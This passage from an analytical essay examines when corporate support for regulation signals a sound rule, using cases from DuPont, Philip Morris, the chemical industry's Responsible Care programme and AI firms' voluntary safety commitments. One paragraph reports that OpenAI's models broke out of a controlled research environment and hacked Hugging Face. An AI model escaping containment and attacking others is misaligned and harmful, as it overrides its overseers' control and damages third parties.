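By then DuPont also had commercial reasons to want restrictions on CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs. Developing each one required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could match. But the substitutes would have no market unless governments restricted the cheaper product. Small producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose the most.

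DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty of September 1987, partly to preempt a faster phase-out of CFCs under American law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to phase them out within 10 years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The treaty required a 50% cut by 2000.

In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already committed to substitutes in 1986. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, spoke more frankly about the business in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*: "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

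The rule was still sound. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of these chemicals. A case study from the business school INSEAD (2026) notes that 30 years after DuPont's decision, scientists documented that the ozone layer was healing. Someone who dismissed the company's support in 1986 as self-interested would have been largely right about DuPont, but wrong to conclude that the limits were a bad idea.

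DuPont's support was also good evidence that substitutes were feasible, since a company that planned to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in them presumably believed it could make them. The head of the EPA drew this conclusion in 1988, when he called the announcement an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could soon be available.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

In 1996 the cigarette manufacturer Philip Morris opposed an attempt by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate its products. The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's rule in 2000. A year later, Philip Morris published a white paper asking Congress to let the agency regulate cigarettes but not ban them. Congress did so in the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009).

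Philip Morris had about half of the American market, and the other major cigarette companies opposed the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains that they feared it would strengthen Philip Morris's dominance, partly by restricting marketing. Small brands need advertising to win customers from a famous one. The law also required FDA approval for many new products but let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without it.

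Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company was the market leader. If they are right, the company's support for a law could not show whether the law was good.

Philip Morris also wanted to restore its reputation as a responsible business, and in 1996 it had begun an 11-year plan to do so, called Project Sunrise. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, warned that supporting regulation could help the company improve its image, create the impression that its cigarettes were becoming safer, and protect it from lawsuits. Their university, UCSF (2005), reported that in Philip Morris's own market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to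 believe that cigarettes can be safe.

To prevent this, the law forbade companies from suggesting that the FDA endorsed their products. In his letter supporting the bill, the head of Philip Morris's parent company objected to provisions that could limit what manufacturers truthfully told customers. Glantz and colleagues suspected that he wanted to advertise FDA regulation.

Cigarette makers soon tried to use the law in court as well. In 2006 a federal judge had ruled that they broke racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. CSP Daily News reported that they later asked her to end the case, arguing that FDA regulation had removed the court's jurisdiction. She refused.

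Earlier compromises had also helped the tobacco industry. A 1965 law put warnings on cigarette packets, but it stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising and gave the companies a defence against lawsuits from smokers. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio. This also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to air in response, which had influenced people more than the advertisements did. Glantz and colleagues identified only one unequivocal victory over tobacco in Congress, the ban on smoking on flights, which the industry had vehemently opposed.

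The soundness of the 2009 law is harder to judge than that of the CFC ban. Leading public health groups supported the law, which let the FDA reduce the nicotine in cigarettes, though not to zero, and restored the states' power to restrict advertising. It also required large pictorial warnings, but cigarette companies fought them in court. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012, the FDA issued another in 2020, and litigation was still delaying the second set at the end of 2022. Although McDaniel and Malone were suspicious of Philip Morris, they considered strong tobacco regulation a critical goal.

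### How a hidden benefit changes the evidence

A hidden benefit makes a company more willing to accept both sound and unsound proposals, which usually moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. The constrained party in the earlier example accepted 30% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, so its acceptance raised the chance that a proposal was sound from 50% to 86%. If a hidden benefit raises those acceptance rates to 80% and 65%, acceptance raises the chance only from 50% to 55%, which is very weak evidence in the proposal's favour.

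A company's acceptance counts against a proposal only if the company is more likely to accept unsound proposals than sound ones. For example, if it would accept 50% of sound proposals and 75% of unsound ones, its acceptance would lower the probability that a proposal is sound from 50% to 40%. A company can be more likely to accept unsound proposals when it gains more from a rule that fails than from one that works.

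DuPont could sell its substitutes only if governments actually phased out CFCs, so its profits depended on the rule working. Philip Morris could gain market share and a better reputation even if smoking didn't fall, and it would lose customers if the law persuaded many people to quit. Its support therefore deserved more suspicion than DuPont's, although both companies expected to benefit.

### The charge of regulatory capture in AI

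Regulatory capture happens when powerful organisations turn regulation to their own advantage. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential to be used this way. The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

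Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, his colleague Amodei (2025) replied in more detail in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

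Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that Sacks had repeated the charge in August 2026. That month, Amodei answered criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing on X that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. In the debate that followed, Sacks objected that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues.

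The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts start-ups. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company that took in $500 million, but about 0.14% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote his statement. Without an exemption, smaller companies would have to spend an even larger share of their revenue. By asking for one, Anthropic gave up part of the advantage that Sacks accused it of seeking.

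Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, however. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the threshold had been $100 million, and legislators raised it to answer the bill's opponents. For the same reason, they dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have applied to Anthropic. Amodei also gave KQED a tactical reason for supporting an exemption: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

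The exemption also doesn't rule out a gain at the expense of large competitors. Anthropic already had a safety framework and staff to carry it out, so a law requiring one would burden it less than it would a rival starting from nothing. But Anthropic would have the same advantage if it had simply taken safety seriously earlier than the rival did.

Sacks's critics could make a similar argument about him, since venture capitalists profit when start-ups face few rules. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the safety rules it and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning seems to go against his own interest, since an investor in Anthropic would profit from such an oligopoly. But he also co-founded the software company Palantir and invests in start-ups, so he may stand to lose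 more from the rules than he would gain.

The accusation has supporters across American politics. On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business did not need to capture the regulations because it had created them. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

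Some critics worry more about preemption than about competition. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (October 2026), Merchant attacked a federal bill that Anthropic was promoting to legislators, calling it "a bad joke". He quoted a Politico report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A bar that high would rarely stop a release, and Congress might consider the problem solved. But no federal law then gave the government even this power, so the bill might still be an improvement if nothing stricter could pass.

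Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, the rules may be worth having. Kahn compared them to food safety laws, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than small restaurants do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to abolish the laws. Opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows why critics need to weigh a rule's benefits as well as who profits from it.

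### Safety research as an argument against law

Companies can also use their safety work to influence what legislators do. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish two ways a company can use technology to reduce the burden of law. It can avoid an existing law, for example by training on artificially generated data and arguing that privacy rules don't apply. It can also change which laws it will face, and Yew and Judge put much of AI safety in this second category.

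Yew and Judge's main example is testing for dangerous capabilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety frameworks, but describe the science of testing as too new to support detailed laws. In its 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that this newness "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research, which makes voluntary testing more respectable. Yew and Judge call this "regulatory backburning", after the practice of lighting a controlled fire to stop a wildfire.

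The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a test can be good enough for a company to use and keep improving, but still unsuitable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge don't argue that the tools are ineffective or that the companies are necessarily insincere. Their evidence shows that safety research can help companies resist binding law, but it doesn't show how often a law would have passed without that research.

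Since their paper came out, voluntary frameworks have helped to produce laws in California, New York and Illinois that are built around them. This counts against the idea that voluntary measures prevent legislation altogether. But it fits a milder version of the theory, in which companies determine what the law contains, since legislators mostly required documents that the companies had designed.

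### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that every frontier developer must behave as a profit-maximiser, whatever its leaders believe. Training frontier models takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and investors can pay for it. These backers won't spend billions on a model that the developer might refuse to release for altruistic reasons, so a developer that puts safety before profit will lose its funding and fall behind. On this view, people should treat AI companies' policy work as ordinary lobbying.

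Supporters of this argument point to OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, when Microsoft, its main backer, was ready to hire him and his staff. They claim that *V* in the threshold rule is zero except where safety is profitable. If a company accepts a rule that seems to cost it more than it gains in reputation, they conclude that the rule must have a hidden benefit for the company.

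Competition is less strict than that, because a company with high revenue can spend some of it unprofitably without falling behind. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, and 1% of that is $650 million. Market pressure may therefore limit how much a company can sacrifice for safety but still allow some sacrifice. Investors also seem more tolerant than the argument assumes. They bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in the same year that it withheld a model from the public and quarrelled with the Defense Department.

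OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is less clear evidence. After its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The pauses must have been expensive, but a company that cared only about profit might also pause after such an incident, for fear of lawsuits or a second attack.

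The weakness in this argument is that almost any sacrifice might pay off eventually, so someone determined to explain it by profit always can. The claim becomes testable only if its supporters say in advance what a profit-maximising company would refuse to do. They do predict that companies will abandon safety commitments once these become inconvenient, and readers can check that prediction against what the companies did later.

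### A test for who is constrained

To find out whether a company gives something up by supporting a rule, one needs to compare its position under the rule with its position if the rule had failed. Failure might have meant no rule at all, or a stricter one. If *N* is the company's position with no rule, *S* its position under the stricter rule and *q* the chance that the stricter rule would have come, then its expected position if the rule had failed is:

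*E* = *q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *N*

The company is constrained only if the rule leaves it worse off than *E*.

Suppose a rule costs a company $20 million, but the company recovers $10 million through its competitors' losses and greater public trust. The company is $10 million worse off than it would be with no rule. A stricter rule would cost it $60 million. If the stricter rule has a 30% chance of passing without the milder one, the company's expected loss is $18 million, so it gains $8 million on average by supporting the milder rule. If the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is $6 million, and supporting the milder rule costs the company $4 million on average.

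| Supporter and rule | With no rule | With the rule | With the likely alternative | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, Montreal Protocol | Low profits from CFCs | A market for expensive substitutes | A faster phase-out under US law | Gains |
| Philip Morris, 2009 tobacco law | A bad reputation and uncertain regulation | A protected lead and a better image | Perhaps a stronger law under a new president | Gains |
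| Anthropic, SB 53 | It publishes a framework voluntarily | Large competitors must publish one too | A stricter law, or a different one in each state | Gains slightly |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, Illinois SB 315 | No state requires audits | Yearly audits from 2028 | Unclear | Gives up a little |

The likely alternative is usually the hardest part to judge, because nobody observes it. Competitors' reactions can provide a clue. The other cigarette companies knew their market well, so their opposition was a good reason to suspect that Philip Morris would gain, though not conclusive, since they had their own interests. A company's earlier lobbying is another clue, because it shows which alternatives the company feared.

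The comparison should use what the company expected when it gave its support, even if events turned out differently. DuPont's plans partly failed. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning methods that needed no substitute from DuPont, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the replacement chemicals. DuPont's support in 1986 still wasn't a sacrifice, because the company had expected to profit.

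## Safety-washing and the record of the chemical industry

DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but it also invested in the substitutes that made the limits workable. Safety-washing means presenting oneself as careful about safety without acting that way. A company does this when, unlike DuPont, it takes credit for a safety rule but does little of what the rule requires.

A company is safety-washing if it keeps advertising a safety promise after breaking it, even if it originally meant to keep it. This can happen without anyone lying, since a safety team may sincerely believe in work that its employer ignores. The term does not cover a company that accepts a rule out of self-interest and then obeys it, or one that means to keep a promise, fails and admits it.

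### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on greenwashing, in which companies mislead people about how environmentally friendly they are. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment, and saved money on laundry. Scholl (2022) proposed the AI version in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. His AI example was a company that wanted to train models to use every software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he had not spoken to anyone who worked on it.

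He probably wasn't the first to use the word. One commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics.

The January 2023 post *Beware safety washing* defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company might choose whichever idea of safety is most convenient, or publicise its safety team but give it little power. The post warned that a company that wins approval this way has less reason to do real safety work.

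Safety-washing can still do some good. Scholl thought the hotel towel signs probably helped the environment slightly. But people who see the signs may overestimate how much the hotel cares.

### Who is fooled?

A commenter on Scholl's post, jimrandomh, found it hard to imagine a smart person believing a claim like the one about software interfaces, and argued that greenwashing works on people who aren't paying much attention, aren't very bright or have a reason to accept the falsehood. But jimrandomh added that such claims could still lead politicians and the general public to put less pressure on AI companies, and that researchers who make AI more powerful might use them to ease their own discomfort. Few people have time to criticise every minor AI company, so even an absurd claim may go unanswered.

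Safety-washing may also mislead people who care deeply about safety. Another commenter, MathiasKB, had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later concluded that the aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution to safety. Scholl replied that people often decide that building more capable AI must somehow help safety because an organisation's leaders pay lip service to it. A company that can recruit such people benefits even if no outside expert believes its claims.

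Whether safety-washing is more profitable than real safety work depends on how much of the reward comes from people who look closely. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to a company. Real safety work costs $6 million, which leaves a gain of $4 million. Advertising alone costs $1 million but impresses only people who don't look closely. If those people account for 70% of the reward, advertising earns $7 million and leaves a gain of $6 million. With these invented figures, real safety work is more profitable only when people who look closely account for more than half of the reward.

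A commenter on *Beware safety washing* pointed out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter worried that "safety-washing" would become a "bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach, and the post's author agreed that this was a good point. It therefore helps to study what adoption predicted in an industry whose conduct researchers could measure, such as the chemical industry.

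### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008). Barnett and King quote a Dow Chemical vice president who realised that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

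The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but did not specify the results they had to achieve. For example, they required ongoing reductions in waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

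Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The association required all its members to adopt the programme's codes, including companies that joined for its lobbying and advice. A member's adoption was therefore weaker evidence of concern for safety than if it had signed the codes separately from joining.

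### Who joined, and what they did next

King and Lenox could test the programme because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA. They studied 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its real emissions were above or below the prediction.

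In 1990, 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care. Companies were more likely to join if they were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. They were also more likely to join if they polluted more than others of their size and type, or were in a dirtier branch of the industry. Membership in 1990 was therefore a reason to expect a company to pollute more than its competitors.

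This makes sense if membership worked as a kind of insurance. A company with dirty plants is more likely to face lawsuits and protests, and after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

Members of Responsible Care could truthfully advertise progress, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 members improved no faster than they had before, while the rest of the industry sped up, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

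The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company or facility only with itself over time. That comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. King and Lenox were cautious about whether the programme slowed improvement and more confident that it hadn't helped.

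### Why a plain comparison misleads

Companies chose whether to join, so members already differed from non-members, a problem economists call self-selection. The same was true of the countries that accepted the IMF's Article VIII. Suppose that joining lowers a plant's pollution by 5 units. Companies whose plants emit 120 units join because they need the good publicity, and companies whose plants emit 100 units stay out. Members end up at 115, so comparing them with non-members suggests that the programme adds 15 units when it removes 5. If the companies that join instead have clean plants that emit 80 units, a programme that does nothing will appear to remove 20.

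Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as plant size. But a company might join because its managers know that an old process will be expensive to clean up, and no public database records what they know.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which change a company's chance of joining but don't affect a plant's pollution in any other way. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits.

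With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take two groups of similar plants. The plants in group A have sister plants elsewhere that face strict local rules, and the plants in group B don't.
2. Compare membership. Suppose that 60% of the plants in group A belong to members of Responsible Care, and 30% of those in group B.
3. Compare pollution. Suppose that plants in group A emit 103 units on average, and plants in group B emit 100.
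4. Divide the difference in pollution by the difference in membership. Membership is 30 percentage points higher in group A and pollution is 3 units higher, so joining adds 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 units to a plant's pollution.

This method compares plants whose sister plants are in different places, and those locations should have little to do with what the plants' managers privately know. It avoids comparing companies that wanted to join with companies that didn't.

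The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant other than through Dow's membership in Responsible Care. If Dow's engineers used what they had learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, the method would make the programme look more effective than it was. It would make the programme look worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The statistical tests in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft found no such problem, but they acknowledged that no test can prove an instrument valid.

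Companies with only one plant required other instruments. One was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such a company probably valued the association for other reasons, and so was more likely to be in the programme.

The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants outside it. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel out three to four years of that decline. Membership might have this effect if it protects companies from outside pressure and they then make less effort to reduce pollution.

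The size of the effect is uncertain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A plain comparison of members and non-members in the same draft showed a gap at least four times as large, so most of that gap came from which companies had joined. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

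### Fewer accidents

The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. After using an instrument to correct for self-selection, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The raw accident rate was higher at member plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than at other plants (1.12).

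That figure is hard to accept in full, because it implies that without the programme members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at other plants. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members with non-members with similar measured characteristics, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That is still a worthwhile improvement, which they valued at $180 million a year.

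The presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explains why the same companies might prevent accidents but not pollution. Accidents are expensive because they lead to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Managers can prevent some of them fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might save nothing by emitting less of them.

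If this explanation is right, members mainly carried out the parts of the programme that paid for themselves. A company's acceptance of a package of promises doesn't show which ones it will keep, but an observer can make a reasonable guess by comparing each one's cost to the company with its savings.

After the 2010 BP oil spill, the national commission on the disaster recommended that oil and gas drilling companies copy Responsible Care, although nobody had yet shown that the programme prevented accidents.

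### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation might need informed outsiders to check on companies and punish those that cheated. The association announced in 2002 that every member would need certification from outside auditors. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same years. This method removes any constant difference between the two groups and any trend they share. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification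 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. The programme also came to add less to what the law already required, which can happen to a voluntary code even if its wording stays the same. In a draft of their paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988.

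Audits of management systems are sometimes useful. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The draft describes two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than other plants did.

The American Chemistry Council still uses outside audits, which nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo, according to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, that figure can't show whether the programme made any difference.

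### A better reputation

Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the share prices of other chemical companies moved over the following five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards.

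Barnett and King tested whether the time since Bhopal explained the change, in case investors had simply forgotten the disaster, and found no significant effect. The improvement came because accidents at members' plants now did less damage to the rest of the industry. Non-members benefited as much as members did.

Barnett and King suggest that the difference came from openness. Members gave thousands of plant tours and helped each other respond to accidents, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears because he had seen how much testing and monitoring the plant did.

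The industry's reputation therefore recovered even though members did no better than non-members at cutting pollution. For pollution, this fits the definition of safety-washing fairly well. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who went further, arguing from once-confidential documents that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But if the programme also prevented accidents, the public had some reason to worry less about them, and the industry deserved that part of its improved reputation.

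King and Lenox's explanation doesn't assume that the companies acted in bad faith. Overfishing directly harms the fishermen who share a fishery, whereas pollution harms chemical companies mainly through their shared reputation. Their association can protect that reputation by improving public opinion of the industry, even if the companies don't pollute less.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies also share a reputation, so an industry association could protect them all by reassuring the public, whether or not their models became safer.

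Under the White House accord, outside auditors will assess companies' internal controls. Responsible Care's certification involved similar audits, which did not measurably reduce emissions or accidents. This is a reason not to expect too much of the accord's audits.

A stronger model may be the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox note that a study of the institute judged it highly successful. A government regulator backed it, and the institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, which in one case led to a shutdown. California can fine developers under SB 53, which gives AI frameworks some government backing, but that power is much weaker than the power to close a nuclear plant.

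It is much harder to say whether AI companies resemble the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care. Dirtier companies were more likely to join that programme, but the Seoul signatories included companies that had already written safety frameworks. Self-selection made Responsible Care look less effective than it was, but it may make AI commitments look more effective than they are.

The largest difference is in what researchers can measure. Chemical companies had to report their emissions in pounds whether or not they belonged to the programme, but no comparable unit exists for the risk that an AI model will escape human control or help someone build a weapon. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, even for ordinary pollution.

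Researchers also cannot count AI catastrophes the way Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 serious accidents in the chemical industry. Smaller incidents are more common, but a company that looks for them carefully will find and report more, so it may appear more dangerous than a careless one.

Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most signed similar commitments at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose Responsible Care partly to avoid this problem, since in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at once. Even with a perfect measure of AI risk, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of a commitment from the effects of everything else that changed in the same year. They can more easily check whether a company published the documents and ran the tests it promised.

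## What AI developers did after making safety commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept the first set of AI promises, which they made to the Biden administration.

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets only the staff who need them use its model weights. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were too vague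 to make clear what would count as keeping them.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published summary. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Someone who knew only that a company had signed should therefore have expected it to show about half of what it had promised.

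### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubted that the earlier group's extra two months explained much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspected that the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflected how a company already worked, much as accepting Article VIII reflected existing policy in countries that had already lifted their restrictions.

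Inflection doesn't fit this pattern. It signed in July 2023 but scored 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and averaged 74%. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41%. Forum membership therefore predicted a company's score better than its signing date did, although sixteen companies are too few to separate the two with any confidence.

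### Which promises the companies kept

The companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products or that they could keep by joining a group. Few could show that they had kept the more demanding ones.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
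| Red-team its models internally | 7 |
| Report its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |

Reporting a model's safety evaluations takes about as much writing as reporting its abilities, but it may reveal weaknesses, while reporting abilities advertises the model. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

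Cost doesn't explain every result. Companies also promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws in their models, which a large company can easily afford, but the average score for that commitment was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

The 92% average for labelling AI-made content is also misleadingly high. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they kept the promise without doing anything. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

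Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The paper's detailed table gives an average of 23%, but only because it gives Palantir full marks, while the summary lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero.

### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For each indicator, the result therefore depends on two things:

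share of companies that score = share that comply × share of those that publish evidence

A result of 17% could mean that 17% of companies comply and all of them publish evidence, or that 68% comply and a quarter of those publish it. The gap between early and late signatories could also come entirely from differences in how much they publish. If both groups kept 80% of their promises, but early signatories published evidence for 86% of the promises they kept and late signatories for 56%, their scores would be about 69% and 45%.

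Secrecy could reasonably explain some of the low scores on weight security, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. But at least one company met each of the indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something. Secrecy explains the low scores on bounties much less well, because a company gains little from offering a reward that nobody knows about.

The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its commitment, but received no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

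Some companies may have scored low on things they had not promised. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a company whose models never passed that level had promised very little about them. The September commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model, whichever version it had signed.

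The study scored only companies that had signed, so its results can't show whether signatories behaved differently from other companies. They also can't show how much the signatories changed, because the automated part of the search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, and a company could earn points for things it was already doing. Apple scored low and was a non-signatory for most of the period, which faintly suggests that signing made a difference, but Apple differs from the other companies in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

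### Three disputed launches

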